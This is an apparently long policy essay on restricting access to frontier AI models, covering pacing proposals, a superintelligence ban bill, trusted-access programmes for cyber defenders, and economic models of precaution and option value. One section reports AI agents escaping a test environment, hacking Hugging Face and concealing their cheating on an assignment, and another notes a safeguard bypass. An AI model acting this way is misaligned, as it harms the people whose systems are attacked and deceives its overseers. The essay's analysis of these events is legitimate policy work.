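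*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law for frontier AI companies. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Companies could not go ahead with models that reached certain levels of capability unless safety and security improved to match.

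Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with a bill to prohibit superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include a system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That threshold is much lower than the word usually implies, and a court might have to decide whether existing products already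 meet it.

| Measure | Effect on who may use a model | Effect on building one |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Makes it harder for unapproved users to run large models | Makes it harder for them to train one; leaves approved developers free |
| Guarding weights and adding safeguards | Keeps thieves and criminals from the dangerous abilities | None |
| Power to block a release | Can keep a finished model from the public | None directly |
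| Power to block training or internal use | Can exclude the developer's own staff | Can stop a training run |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Bars one use, improving future frontier models | Slows the next model |
| Federal approval before deployment | Keeps an advanced model closed until officials agree | None directly |
| Pause, with a permanent ban on superintelligence | Bars anyone from deploying a superintelligent system | Stops advanced work until rules exist, and superintelligence for good |

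The waiting period is unusual because it restricts access to a finished model in order to slow development, while ordinary customers could still use the model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model from November to at least January and paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the plan, added that safety and security staff may use a new model during the 14 days, and that the release pause will last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. Only the release pause keeps the public out, and Anthropic imposed it because of misuse rather than self-improvement.

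Several people who share Amodei's fears think he proposes far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote for the AI Futures Project that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. He estimated that the six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, since research would continue meanwhile, though he thought this estimate somewhat low. These figures come from the group's own model and are very uncertain, but they show the rough scale. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagined six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. At 14 days each, the waits would total twelve weeks.

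They disagree about how long it would take to learn to build such systems safely. In September Amodei thought that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the problem, but thought current ones offered plenty to study. In November he still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland believes many years are needed. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause now and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubted that careful operation plus moderate caution would be enough, and thought Anthropic's effort to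 stay in front pushed its rivals to hurry too. Nobody knows how long the alignment work will take, so a delay of a few months could be valuable or nearly worthless.

### When the danger lies in the system

People who propose limits on users assume that the danger comes from users. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (CBS News, *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*). METR later found that roughly 700 AI agents had taken part over six days, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). The agents were looking for answers that would help them complete an assignment, and they tried to hide their cheating (Axios,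 *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

No customer told the models to do this. Identity checks, a list of vetted defenders or an export ban would have made no difference, because the agents were already running inside the company that built them.

Supporters of controlled access can reply that if a leading developer can lose control of its models during a test, so can a less careful organisation, and every additional operator adds to the risk. Nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model that misbehaves, as a developer can with a closed one. This is a fair argument for limiting how many people run a model known to behave badly. But limiting access doesn't address the risk from the most capable and least tested models, which are usually on the developer's own computers.

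For those models, the restriction has to apply to the developer. Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attack on a competitor. Sanders, who wants to go further than Amodei, cited the attack when he announced his bill. Under the bill, a regulator would supervise the removal of abilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

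Defenders of open access can accept stricter rules for testing inside companies without changing their position on released models. Better isolation, monitoring and outside inspection would have addressed what went wrong in July, and none requires denying the public access to a model that has passed its tests. Resilience also helps against an escaped program. Wide access might even reveal such behaviour sooner, because more researchers could look for it.

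The AI Futures Project objects to relying on resilience in the longer run. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to use AI too, but if the defenders' systems are also misaligned, it argues, those systems may ignore instructions or strike a deal with the attackers' systems. The group allows that defence might still work if some systems were trustworthy. Its worry applies equally to giving the best models only to vetted defenders, since vetting a model's users does not make the model aligned.

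## The case for giving defenders access first

Some researchers, and the companies that now hold models back, defend a narrower restriction. When tests show that a particular model can do something dangerous, they would limit access to it for a set time and let the people who protect computer systems use it first. This adds a time limit to the demonstrated-capability argument, which relies on evidence of what a model can do and does not require AI to be unlike every earlier technology. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had missed, even though they had run the faulty line five million times.

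The time limit does depend on a forecast, though. Defenders need a head start only if attackers will soon have the same ability.

### Why a dangerous ability is hard to contain

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explained why she expected attackers to catch up. She was responding to the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. She agreed with them that advanced AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or release new bioweapons, that some would try, and that society was not ready. But she rejected their conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep such models from spreading.

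Her reason was that training the best model of the day gets steadily more expensive, while the cost of reproducing a given level of ability falls fast once someone has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can therefore follow the most advanced models by watching a few enormous clusters, but to stop terrorists from getting one fixed ability, such as help for a novice in hacking the power grid, it has to control smaller and smaller machines.

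Toner compared this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch only the big enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner thought supporters of open models were wrong to stop at the argument that controls may fail, since the danger remains even if they do. She proposed using the "adaptation buffer", which Google calls an adaptation window, the period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders can use AI to find flaws during this period, but much of what Toner suggested needs no AI: training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning how the economy would recover from a major attack, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling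 protective equipment.

Developers can lengthen the window by keeping new models private for longer, which Toner supported as a limited form of nonproliferation. Researchers can also lengthen it by getting better at predicting dangerous abilities, so that preparations start sooner. Toner thought that by 2025 the window had already opened for models that help novices make known pathogens.

She did not promise that this would work, because several new threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. She also excluded AI systems that act against people on their own from her argument, because humanity has no experience adapting to them. Her argument therefore offers little help with an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

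### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, turned a similar idea into advice for developers. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, also from 2025, proposed "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. It has three levels:

- **Promote access**, for lower-risk abilities. The developer leaves them open and actively encourages important defenders to adopt them.
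- **Manage access**, for medium-risk abilities. The developer controls distribution and puts certain defenders first.
- **Deny by default**, for the highest-risk abilities. The developer refuses most people, but still gives priority to defenders so that they can prepare.

The developer chooses a level based on what the model can do and on the role and skill of each group of defenders. Even the mildest level requires the developer to do more than release the model openly. A tool can't protect a hospital that never installs it, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that organisations adopt tools slowly.

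### How three companies choose defenders

Anthropic built Project Glasswing around organisations whose software is widely used. Its 11 outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use Mythos Preview to scan their own and open-source code, and to stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In return, partners were to share what they learned as far as they could.

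In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By June the first group had found over 10,000 serious flaws. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the "Specialized Access" tier of a broader programme, for which security professionals can apply.

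OpenAI puts more weight on who the individual user is. When it started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, it verified individuals automatically and offered organisations a limited partnership. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that the company was opening the programme in April to thousands of professionals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, this model refuses fewer security requests and can check a finished program for flaws without its source code.

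Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's release with Anthropic's much narrower one. OpenAI's method reaches more defenders, including people who work alone, but an identity check is better at establishing who someone is than what they intend. Anthropic could look closely at 50 organisations, which would have been much harder with thousands of individuals.

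Google's Fairwind Program falls between the two. Flynn (2026) announced it on September 2 in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, with more than 650 partners: governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and technology companies whose software many others depend on. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. An approved organisation may give access only to its own security teams, must track how employees use the model, and may not share or resell it.

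Fairwind began with a specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. At the end of September, Google added Gemini 4 Argon, its new general-purpose model. In *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, Zorz (2026) reported that these defenders would get a version without cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers waited for a version with guardrails.

### One model in two versions

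Project Glasswing withheld all of Claude Mythos Preview because it was good at hacking, so even chemists and translators had to do without it. Later releases avoid much of this problem by offering the same underlying model in two versions, one for the public with the riskiest functions blocked and one for vetted users with fewer limits.

Anthropic calls the public version Fable and the restricted one Mythos. In version 5.1, released in September, Fable still blocked or diverted high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences, while Mythos relaxed those safeguards for approved defenders and researchers, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

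Google did much the same with Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon: protezioni contro usi illeciti del modello* (Colantuoni, 2026) reports that Google released the model to the public about two weeks after the Fairwind partners got it. In Google's own tests, the public version refuses to write code that exploits a flaw. Google also checks for attempts to trick the model during conversations. One check reads the request in the context of what came before, another looks for harmful inputs that seem innocent, and a third follows the model's reasoning and can end the conversation.

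If the public gets a filtered version and vetted defenders get a fuller one, the public loses one function rather than the whole model. But public safety then depends on the filter, and the early record was poor. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. It released Fable 5 a week later, and within three days US officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. A filter with one bypass can still be useful, since attackers have to find the bypass and the developer can fix it on its own servers. But the bypass suggests that vetted defenders may have a shorter lead than the release dates imply.

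The design also works only for closed models, since anyone who had Fable's weights could turn it into something close to Mythos.

### What triggers a restriction

A developer that uses test results to decide who gets a model should say beforehand which results would matter. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does this with "critical capability levels". Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model without safeguards would need to cause severe harm in a particular way.

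Google tests a new model before its first outside release, and tries to give it the tools and computing power that a real attacker might add. It also sets an alert threshold below the critical level, to leave a margin. Suppose the critical level were breaking into a well-defended network without help, which takes ten steps, and the alert threshold were six steps. A model that managed seven would set off the alert. Google would then study how close the model was to the critical level and draw up a response, usually more safeguards.

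Google can still release a model that reaches the critical level for misuse, but it has to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google considers how well the safeguards work, what similar models the public can already use, how often related harm has happened, and how widely it will release the model. This last factor can justify a gated release, because a model that is too risky to release to everyone may be acceptable for 650 organisations that Google has checked.

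Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) follows this procedure. Google assessed Argon against its critical level for cyberattacks and brought in outside testers. It then examined which misuse the safeguards covered and how well they withstood attempts to get around them. The report includes Fairwind, a form of trusted access, among the safety measures. Google assesses each danger separately, so a model can be a concern in one field and not in another. For example, it found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

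Google considers marginal risk by including similar models in its decision. This is sensible, and it provides a reason to end a restriction once a rival releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. It also means that the least careful developer can loosen the limits for everyone else. Google acknowledges that some of its safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

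Thresholds do not settle every case either, since Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its policy had not required it to.

### A proposal for public tiers

In all these schemes the developer sets the threshold and picks the users. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would give both jobs to public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes working to an international standard. They propose three tiers:

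| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2. Exploration | Research, development and business | Registered users, with stricter checks as capability rises | Open or gated |
| 3. Frontier | The most capable systems and the highest-stakes work | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Not downloadable |

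Regulators would score a system on four scales: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences are in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. The system's highest score would be its tier. A maths tutor might score 1 for capability, consequences and purpose, but 3 for autonomy because it can start other AI agents and obtain its own computing power. It would be in tier 3, and calling it educational would not lower that.

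Toh and Jain also express access as a number from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the model anonymously). The permitted maximum falls as capability, autonomy or possible harm increases, and rises with demonstrated safety. It reaches 0 at a ceiling above which nobody should build the system. They give no formula for the maximum, so the mathematics expresses the principle, but a regulator couldn't use it to set a specific limit.

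Their main evidence concerns open weights. Researchers removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing, so tests of the original model are weak evidence about the copies people will use. That is a good reason to keep some models off the internet, but it does not answer Toner's objection. If "frontier" means the best models of the day, a dangerous model could drop to a lower tier just because better ones appear. If it means a fixed level of danger, regulators will have to control models at that level even as they get cheaper every year. Toh and Jain mix the two definitions, describing Tier 3 as systems at or near the frontier but wanting its boundary to depend mainly on tests for dangerous abilities. They concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish anyway, and expect only to make the spread of frontier models rarer and costlier.

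### A worked timeline

How much a head start helps depends on how long repairs take. Suppose a company gives selected defenders a new model at month 0. At month 6, another developer publishes an open-weight model that is just as good, and attackers start using it. Each defender needs a model this good to find the flaws in its systems, and then needs either three or nine months to repair them. For simplicity, assume that nobody steals the first model or gets past its safeguards, and that attackers cannot find these flaws any other way.

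| Defender | Repairs take 3 months | Repairs take 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted at month 0 | Finishes at month 3, never exposed | Finishes at month 9, exposed for 3 months |
| Shut out until month 6 | Finishes at month 9, exposed for 3 months | Finishes at month 15, exposed for 9 months |
| Anyone, if the company had released the model to all at month 0 | Finishes at month 3, exposed for 3 months | Finishes at month 9, exposed for 9 months |

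The six-month restriction fully protects the fast defender with early access and cuts the slow one's exposure from nine months to three. Defenders without early access are exposed for as long as they would have been after an open release, but starting six months later. The delay helps them if they use it for work that does not require the model, such as testing backups.

Many of those without early access, however, rely on patches from others. If a software company with early access finishes a patch at month 3 and a hospital needs three months to install it, the hospital is safe at month 6, just in time. If installation takes nine months, the hospital is exposed from month 6 to month 12. With an open release at the start, it would have been exposed for all twelve months. The gain may be smaller in practice, because attackers can study a published patch to work out what it fixed.

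Toner's two ways of lengthening the window both help the slow defender who gets early access. That defender finishes in time if the open-weight model arrives at month 9 instead of month 6. It also finishes in time if a good forecast lets it do three months of the work, such as replacing old equipment, before month 0, and forecasting doesn't delay anyone's access to a model.

A six-month head start is plausible but can't be relied on. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reported that, in most assessments, China either already had such abilities or would develop them in slightly less than a year. If hostile hackers have an equal model at month 0, defenders get no head start and the first row of the table becomes the same as the last. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*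 (2026) concluded that controlled access may slow the spread of offensive abilities but is unlikely to last.

### Large firms and small defenders

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, a Hacker News user complained that the company was choosing who would benefit, and that the gains would go to "existing industry heavyweights". For example, smaller companies without the model could lose customers to CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Google takes Fairwind applications through its cloud sales staff and tells anyone who is not a cloud customer how to become one.

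Large firms maintain the software everyone else uses, so a developer with time to vet only 50 organisations should probably start with them. This usual reply is convincing on security grounds, but it leaves those firms with a commercial advantage. Clear admission rules would help. According to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*, Google published neither selection criteria nor a general release date when it introduced an earlier cyber model in July. Fairwind's published terms are an improvement, and OpenAI goes further by letting individual researchers apply.

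Small defenders have a harder problem. The researchers who coined the term "differential access" complained in Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview after the June expansion.

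The companies do offer outsiders some help. Anthropic sells a product that uses its public models to scan code for flaws, and any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender, Google's code-repair agent, with publicly available models. Google has also put $36 million into 35 clinics that have given free, hands-on security help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities. The clinics may matter more than the software, because a small water utility probably has too few people who can fix the flaws the software finds. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the companies' programmes are too limited and that the federal government should lead a larger effort.

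R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* objects to tiered access more generally. R Street thinks that AI has not changed the basic task of finding and patching flaws before someone exploits them, and that there are better ways to protect systems than rationing the best tools. The task is the same, but who gets the tools first can still determine whether defenders patch a flaw before attackers exploit it.

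### When a temporary limit ends

The software developer Simon Willison was among those left without access when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April. He found the security risks credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". This trade-off is easier to accept if the restriction is temporary. Anthropic said it would report within 90 days on what it had learned, but it set no deadline for lifting the restriction. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped eventually to release other models of the same class.

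For most purposes the wait was short. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, and Argon reached the public in about two weeks. But the less restricted versions, Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.1, went only to small sets of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Each new model starts a new waiting period, so a series of temporary limits could exclude the same people for years.

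Toner's reasoning suggests that a restriction should end when attackers can freely download an equally capable model, rather than on a fixed date, because withholding the restricted model from defenders no longer delays attackers at that point. A developer could commit in advance to lift the restriction when an open-weight model matches the restricted one on the same tests, and could publish the test results so that outsiders can hold it to that promise.

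## Whether being new is a reason to restrict a technology

The novelty argument would justify restricting AI even if no test had found anything dangerous, whereas the case for giving defenders access first starts from tests of a particular model. Lawyers and economists have disagreed for decades about how much caution is justified when a technology's harms are unknown. They were mostly debating chemicals, power stations and wild land, but economists have recently applied the same reasoning to AI.

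### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Some versions are much stronger than others. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. A group of scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further, calling for precautions against any threat to health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on whoever wanted to carry out the activity.

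In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepted the weak versions of the principle, which allow precautions without proof of harm, just as people buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down. He objected to the strong version, which demands regulation of any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argued that this version gives no guidance, because every choice carries risks, including the choice to do nothing. A government that keeps a new medicine off the market spares patients the side effects but leaves them with the disease. Applied consistently, the strong version would forbid both approving the medicine and refusing it, and it would likewise forbid both releasing and restricting any dual-use AI model.

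Sunstein thought the strong precautionary principle seems usable only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, and they worry more about unfamiliar risks than about familiar ones that are statistically larger. This probably explains some of the appeal of the novelty argument, though an unfamiliar risk may still be large.

Sachs (2011) defends the strong version of the precautionary principle, using American chemicals law to argue that it is more than a vague abstraction. A burden of proof can work if officials specify what a company has to show, and for a single chemical they can name the tests. It is much harder to specify what would prove a general-purpose model safe, because people use it for so many different tasks.

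Sunstein suggested matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. By this standard, the fact that a model is new is a good reason to study it, but considering limits would take stronger evidence, such as a test in which the model breaks into a computer network.

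### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty with waiting for better evidence. While a technology is young, a government can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their lives and businesses around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

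In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) gave nuclear power as an example of such entrenchment. Military needs drove the early choice of reactor designs, and the industry kept building on them although other designs might have been safer and more efficient. Gans feared that AI developers were similarly concentrating on a few architectures, which would leave a regulator who later discovered a harm with no better alternative.

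Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is new, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to control. People who want early restrictions often cite the second half, but the first half counts against them, since a government that acts early has to guess what to restrict. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove mistaken. In a similar spirit, Gans proposed spending public money on AI architectures that the market neglects.

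A developer can withdraw a hosted AI model within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but nobody can recall published weights. Not knowing much about a new model is therefore a stronger reason to keep its weights private for a while than to keep the public from using it.

### What waiting is worth

Economists can put a value on keeping a decision open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. The owner can preserve it this year and still build next year, but can't restore the wilderness after building. If the owner will know more next year, preservation has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, and many economists now call it option value. They thought building at once could still be the better choice,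 despite being irreversible, if its benefits were larger.

Fisher returned to the subject two decades later in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). He stressed that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a new technology earns 10 in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a single loss of 300 that nobody can undo. Releasing it now is worth

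20 − (0.05 × 300) = 20 − 15 = 5.

Now suppose that waiting one period reveals for certain whether the technology is dangerous, and that the government releases it only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth

0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

Waiting gives up the first period's earnings but removes the risk of the loss, and it comes out well ahead.

In practice an investigation may find nothing conclusive. Let q be the chance that waiting reveals the truth. If it doesn't, the government should keep the technology off the market, because releasing it in the second period without knowing the truth would be worth 10 − 15 = −5. So waiting is worth 9.5q, which beats immediate release only if q is above about 0.53. If q is zero, waiting amounts to a permanent ban on a technology that was worth releasing.

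The result is also sensitive to the chance of danger:

| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting if the truth is certain to emerge | When waiting beats releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11 | 9.7 | Never |
| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | If q is above about 0.53 |
| 7% | −1 | 9.3 | Always, though if q is zero it amounts to a ban |

The right policy changes completely between 3% and 7%, and nobody can estimate the danger of an unfamiliar technology that precisely. So a government can't use the calculation to decide whether to hold back a particular AI model. But the calculation does show that anyone who wants a delay has to explain what people will learn in the meantime and how likely they are to learn it.

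The case for waiting is weaker if the developer could withdraw a dangerous product after the first period and so limit the loss to 30. Releasing now would then be worth 10 + 9.5 − 1.5 = 18, almost twice as much as waiting. This roughly describes a hosted model whose harms build up slowly, but it is a poor description of a model that could help someone start an epidemic in its first week.

The other change is to add a rival. Suppose that a foreign company may release an equally dangerous product during the wait, that its earnings go elsewhere, and that the loss of 300 happens only once, whoever causes it. If the chance of such a release is r, and waiting would otherwise reveal the truth for certain, waiting is worth 9.5 − 15r, which beats immediate release only if r is below 0.3. Open-weight developers have often been only months behind the leading companies, so r may well be above 0.3 for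 a one-year delay.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, applied this reasoning to law. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, he thought they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. He also favoured special precautions against the worst outcomes when catastrophe is possible. This is a much better argument for restriction than the strong precautionary principle, because it treats precaution as an expense with a specific purpose. But it applies only when the harm is irreversible and regulators can learn more about it over time, and a new technology may meet neither condition.

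### Learning by waiting or by using

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) distinguished two ways of learning about an irreversible project. People can sometimes learn what they need to know without starting it, as when biologists study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing. In other cases only the project itself provides the information, as when a company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. The need to learn is then a reason to begin, at least on a small scale. Fisher and Hanemann thought the first case was more common in environmental disputes, but considered this a question of fact. Recent economic work on AI is divided between the same two cases.

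#### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster, but no one knows whether or when. If a disaster happens, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some of the industries that switched can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

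The crucial assumption is that people learn simply because time passes, no matter how few industries have switched. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. An industry should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the current chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage that would follow. The industries with the least potential for harm switch first, and adoption speeds up late, once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

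As an illustration, the two economists assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If there is one, it arrives after 20 years on average, leaves half of the industries that use AI unable to switch back, and causes damage of one to five times an industry's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, it reaches every industry in about 40 years under the best schedule. If it grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. The faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because the potential damage grows faster too, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the enormous benefits still to come. When the potential damage is small, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

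These long delays come largely from the assumption that people learn slowly. After 20 uneventful years, the estimated chance of disaster falls only from 20% to about 8%. If a disaster took two years on average to arrive instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption in about 12 or 13 years. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledged huge uncertainty about the numbers and asked readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

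They also showed that unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because the companies bear only part of the damage. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. One remedy is to let low-risk industries use the technology freely and bar the riskiest ones until the danger looks small enough. Because this restricts uses rather than users, it gives little support to withholding a model from the public altogether. It might keep AI from running a power grid while letting anyone use the same model to write letters.

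#### Gans's case for learning through use

Gans's model instead assumes that people discover a harm only by using AI, and that the more they use it, the more likely they are to discover it. He called this "learning by doing", and learning that needs no public use "lab learning".

Allowing the use of AI can be worthwhile even when the expected harm exceeds the immediate benefit, because use reveals whether it is harmful. Suppose that AI provides a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, causes damage of 4 in each. A government that considered only the first period would reject it if the chance of harm were above 25%. But if everyone uses it in the first period, the government will learn of any harm and can stop its use before the second. If the government values the second period at 90% of the first, full use in the first period is worthwhile up to a chance of harm of about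 39%.

This assumes that people can stop using AI. If they can't, a government that expects AI to be beneficial should be more careful than it would be if it couldn't learn more later. A moderately pessimistic government, which would otherwise refuse AI entirely, may do better to allow a little of it as an experiment.

| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans |
|---|---|---|
| How people learn about harm | Time passes, whatever the level of use | People use AI, and more use reveals more |
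| Whether they can stop using AI | Some industries can't | He considers both possibilities |
| What a government should do | Start slowly and speed up if no disaster occurs | If use is reversible, allow it fully unless harm is too likely; if not, a limited start may be best |

When Gans added learning in the lab to his model and made adoption irreversible, he too found that the prospect of learning could justify delay. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how people discover AI's harms, which varies from harm to harm.

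Developers can test a model for hacking ability before release, which is how Anthropic found that ability in Claude Mythos Preview. A short delay for such tests has a clear purpose and ends when the tests do. Effects on human behaviour are harder to study in a laboratory. Gans gave the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short run but changes how people behave once it is widespread. AI in schools could instead look worse in early tests than it turns out to be, if it discourages students at first but later gives them more personal teaching. It is also hard to predict whether criminals will choose to use a tool, and the wave of misuse feared from GPT-2 never came. Keeping a model from the public because of such unknowns delays any harm, but it also delays learning what the effects are.

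#### Limited release as an experiment

A small release might reveal harms while doing less damage than a large one. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a trial in which adding users makes a useful result more likely, until more users would reveal nothing new. They assumed that developers bear little of the harm and are more optimistic than the public. Such developers run larger trials than they should, and later release some products that do more harm than good. A tax on the harm doesn't fully correct this, because a developer who expects little harm also expects to pay little tax. The best policy in the model is for a regulator to either allow immediate release or require a trial, and after a trial to approve or withdraw the product.

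Guerreiro and colleagues cited Project Glasswing as a real example of such a trial. It is a good example of a company limiting a release while it learns, but it could not reveal how dangerous the AI would be in public, because Anthropic picked participants it could trust and their behaviour is poor evidence of what criminals would do. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, whereas one hostile user of a hacking tool might do more damage than a million others.

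### Radical optionality

If delay is worth only what people learn from it, a government needs the means to learn. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay published in April, would build those means before restricting anything much. They start from four assumptions:

- AI could within ten years bring a change as large as the industrial revolution.
- Nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks such AI would have.
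- A dual-use technology this important to national security will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology arrives.

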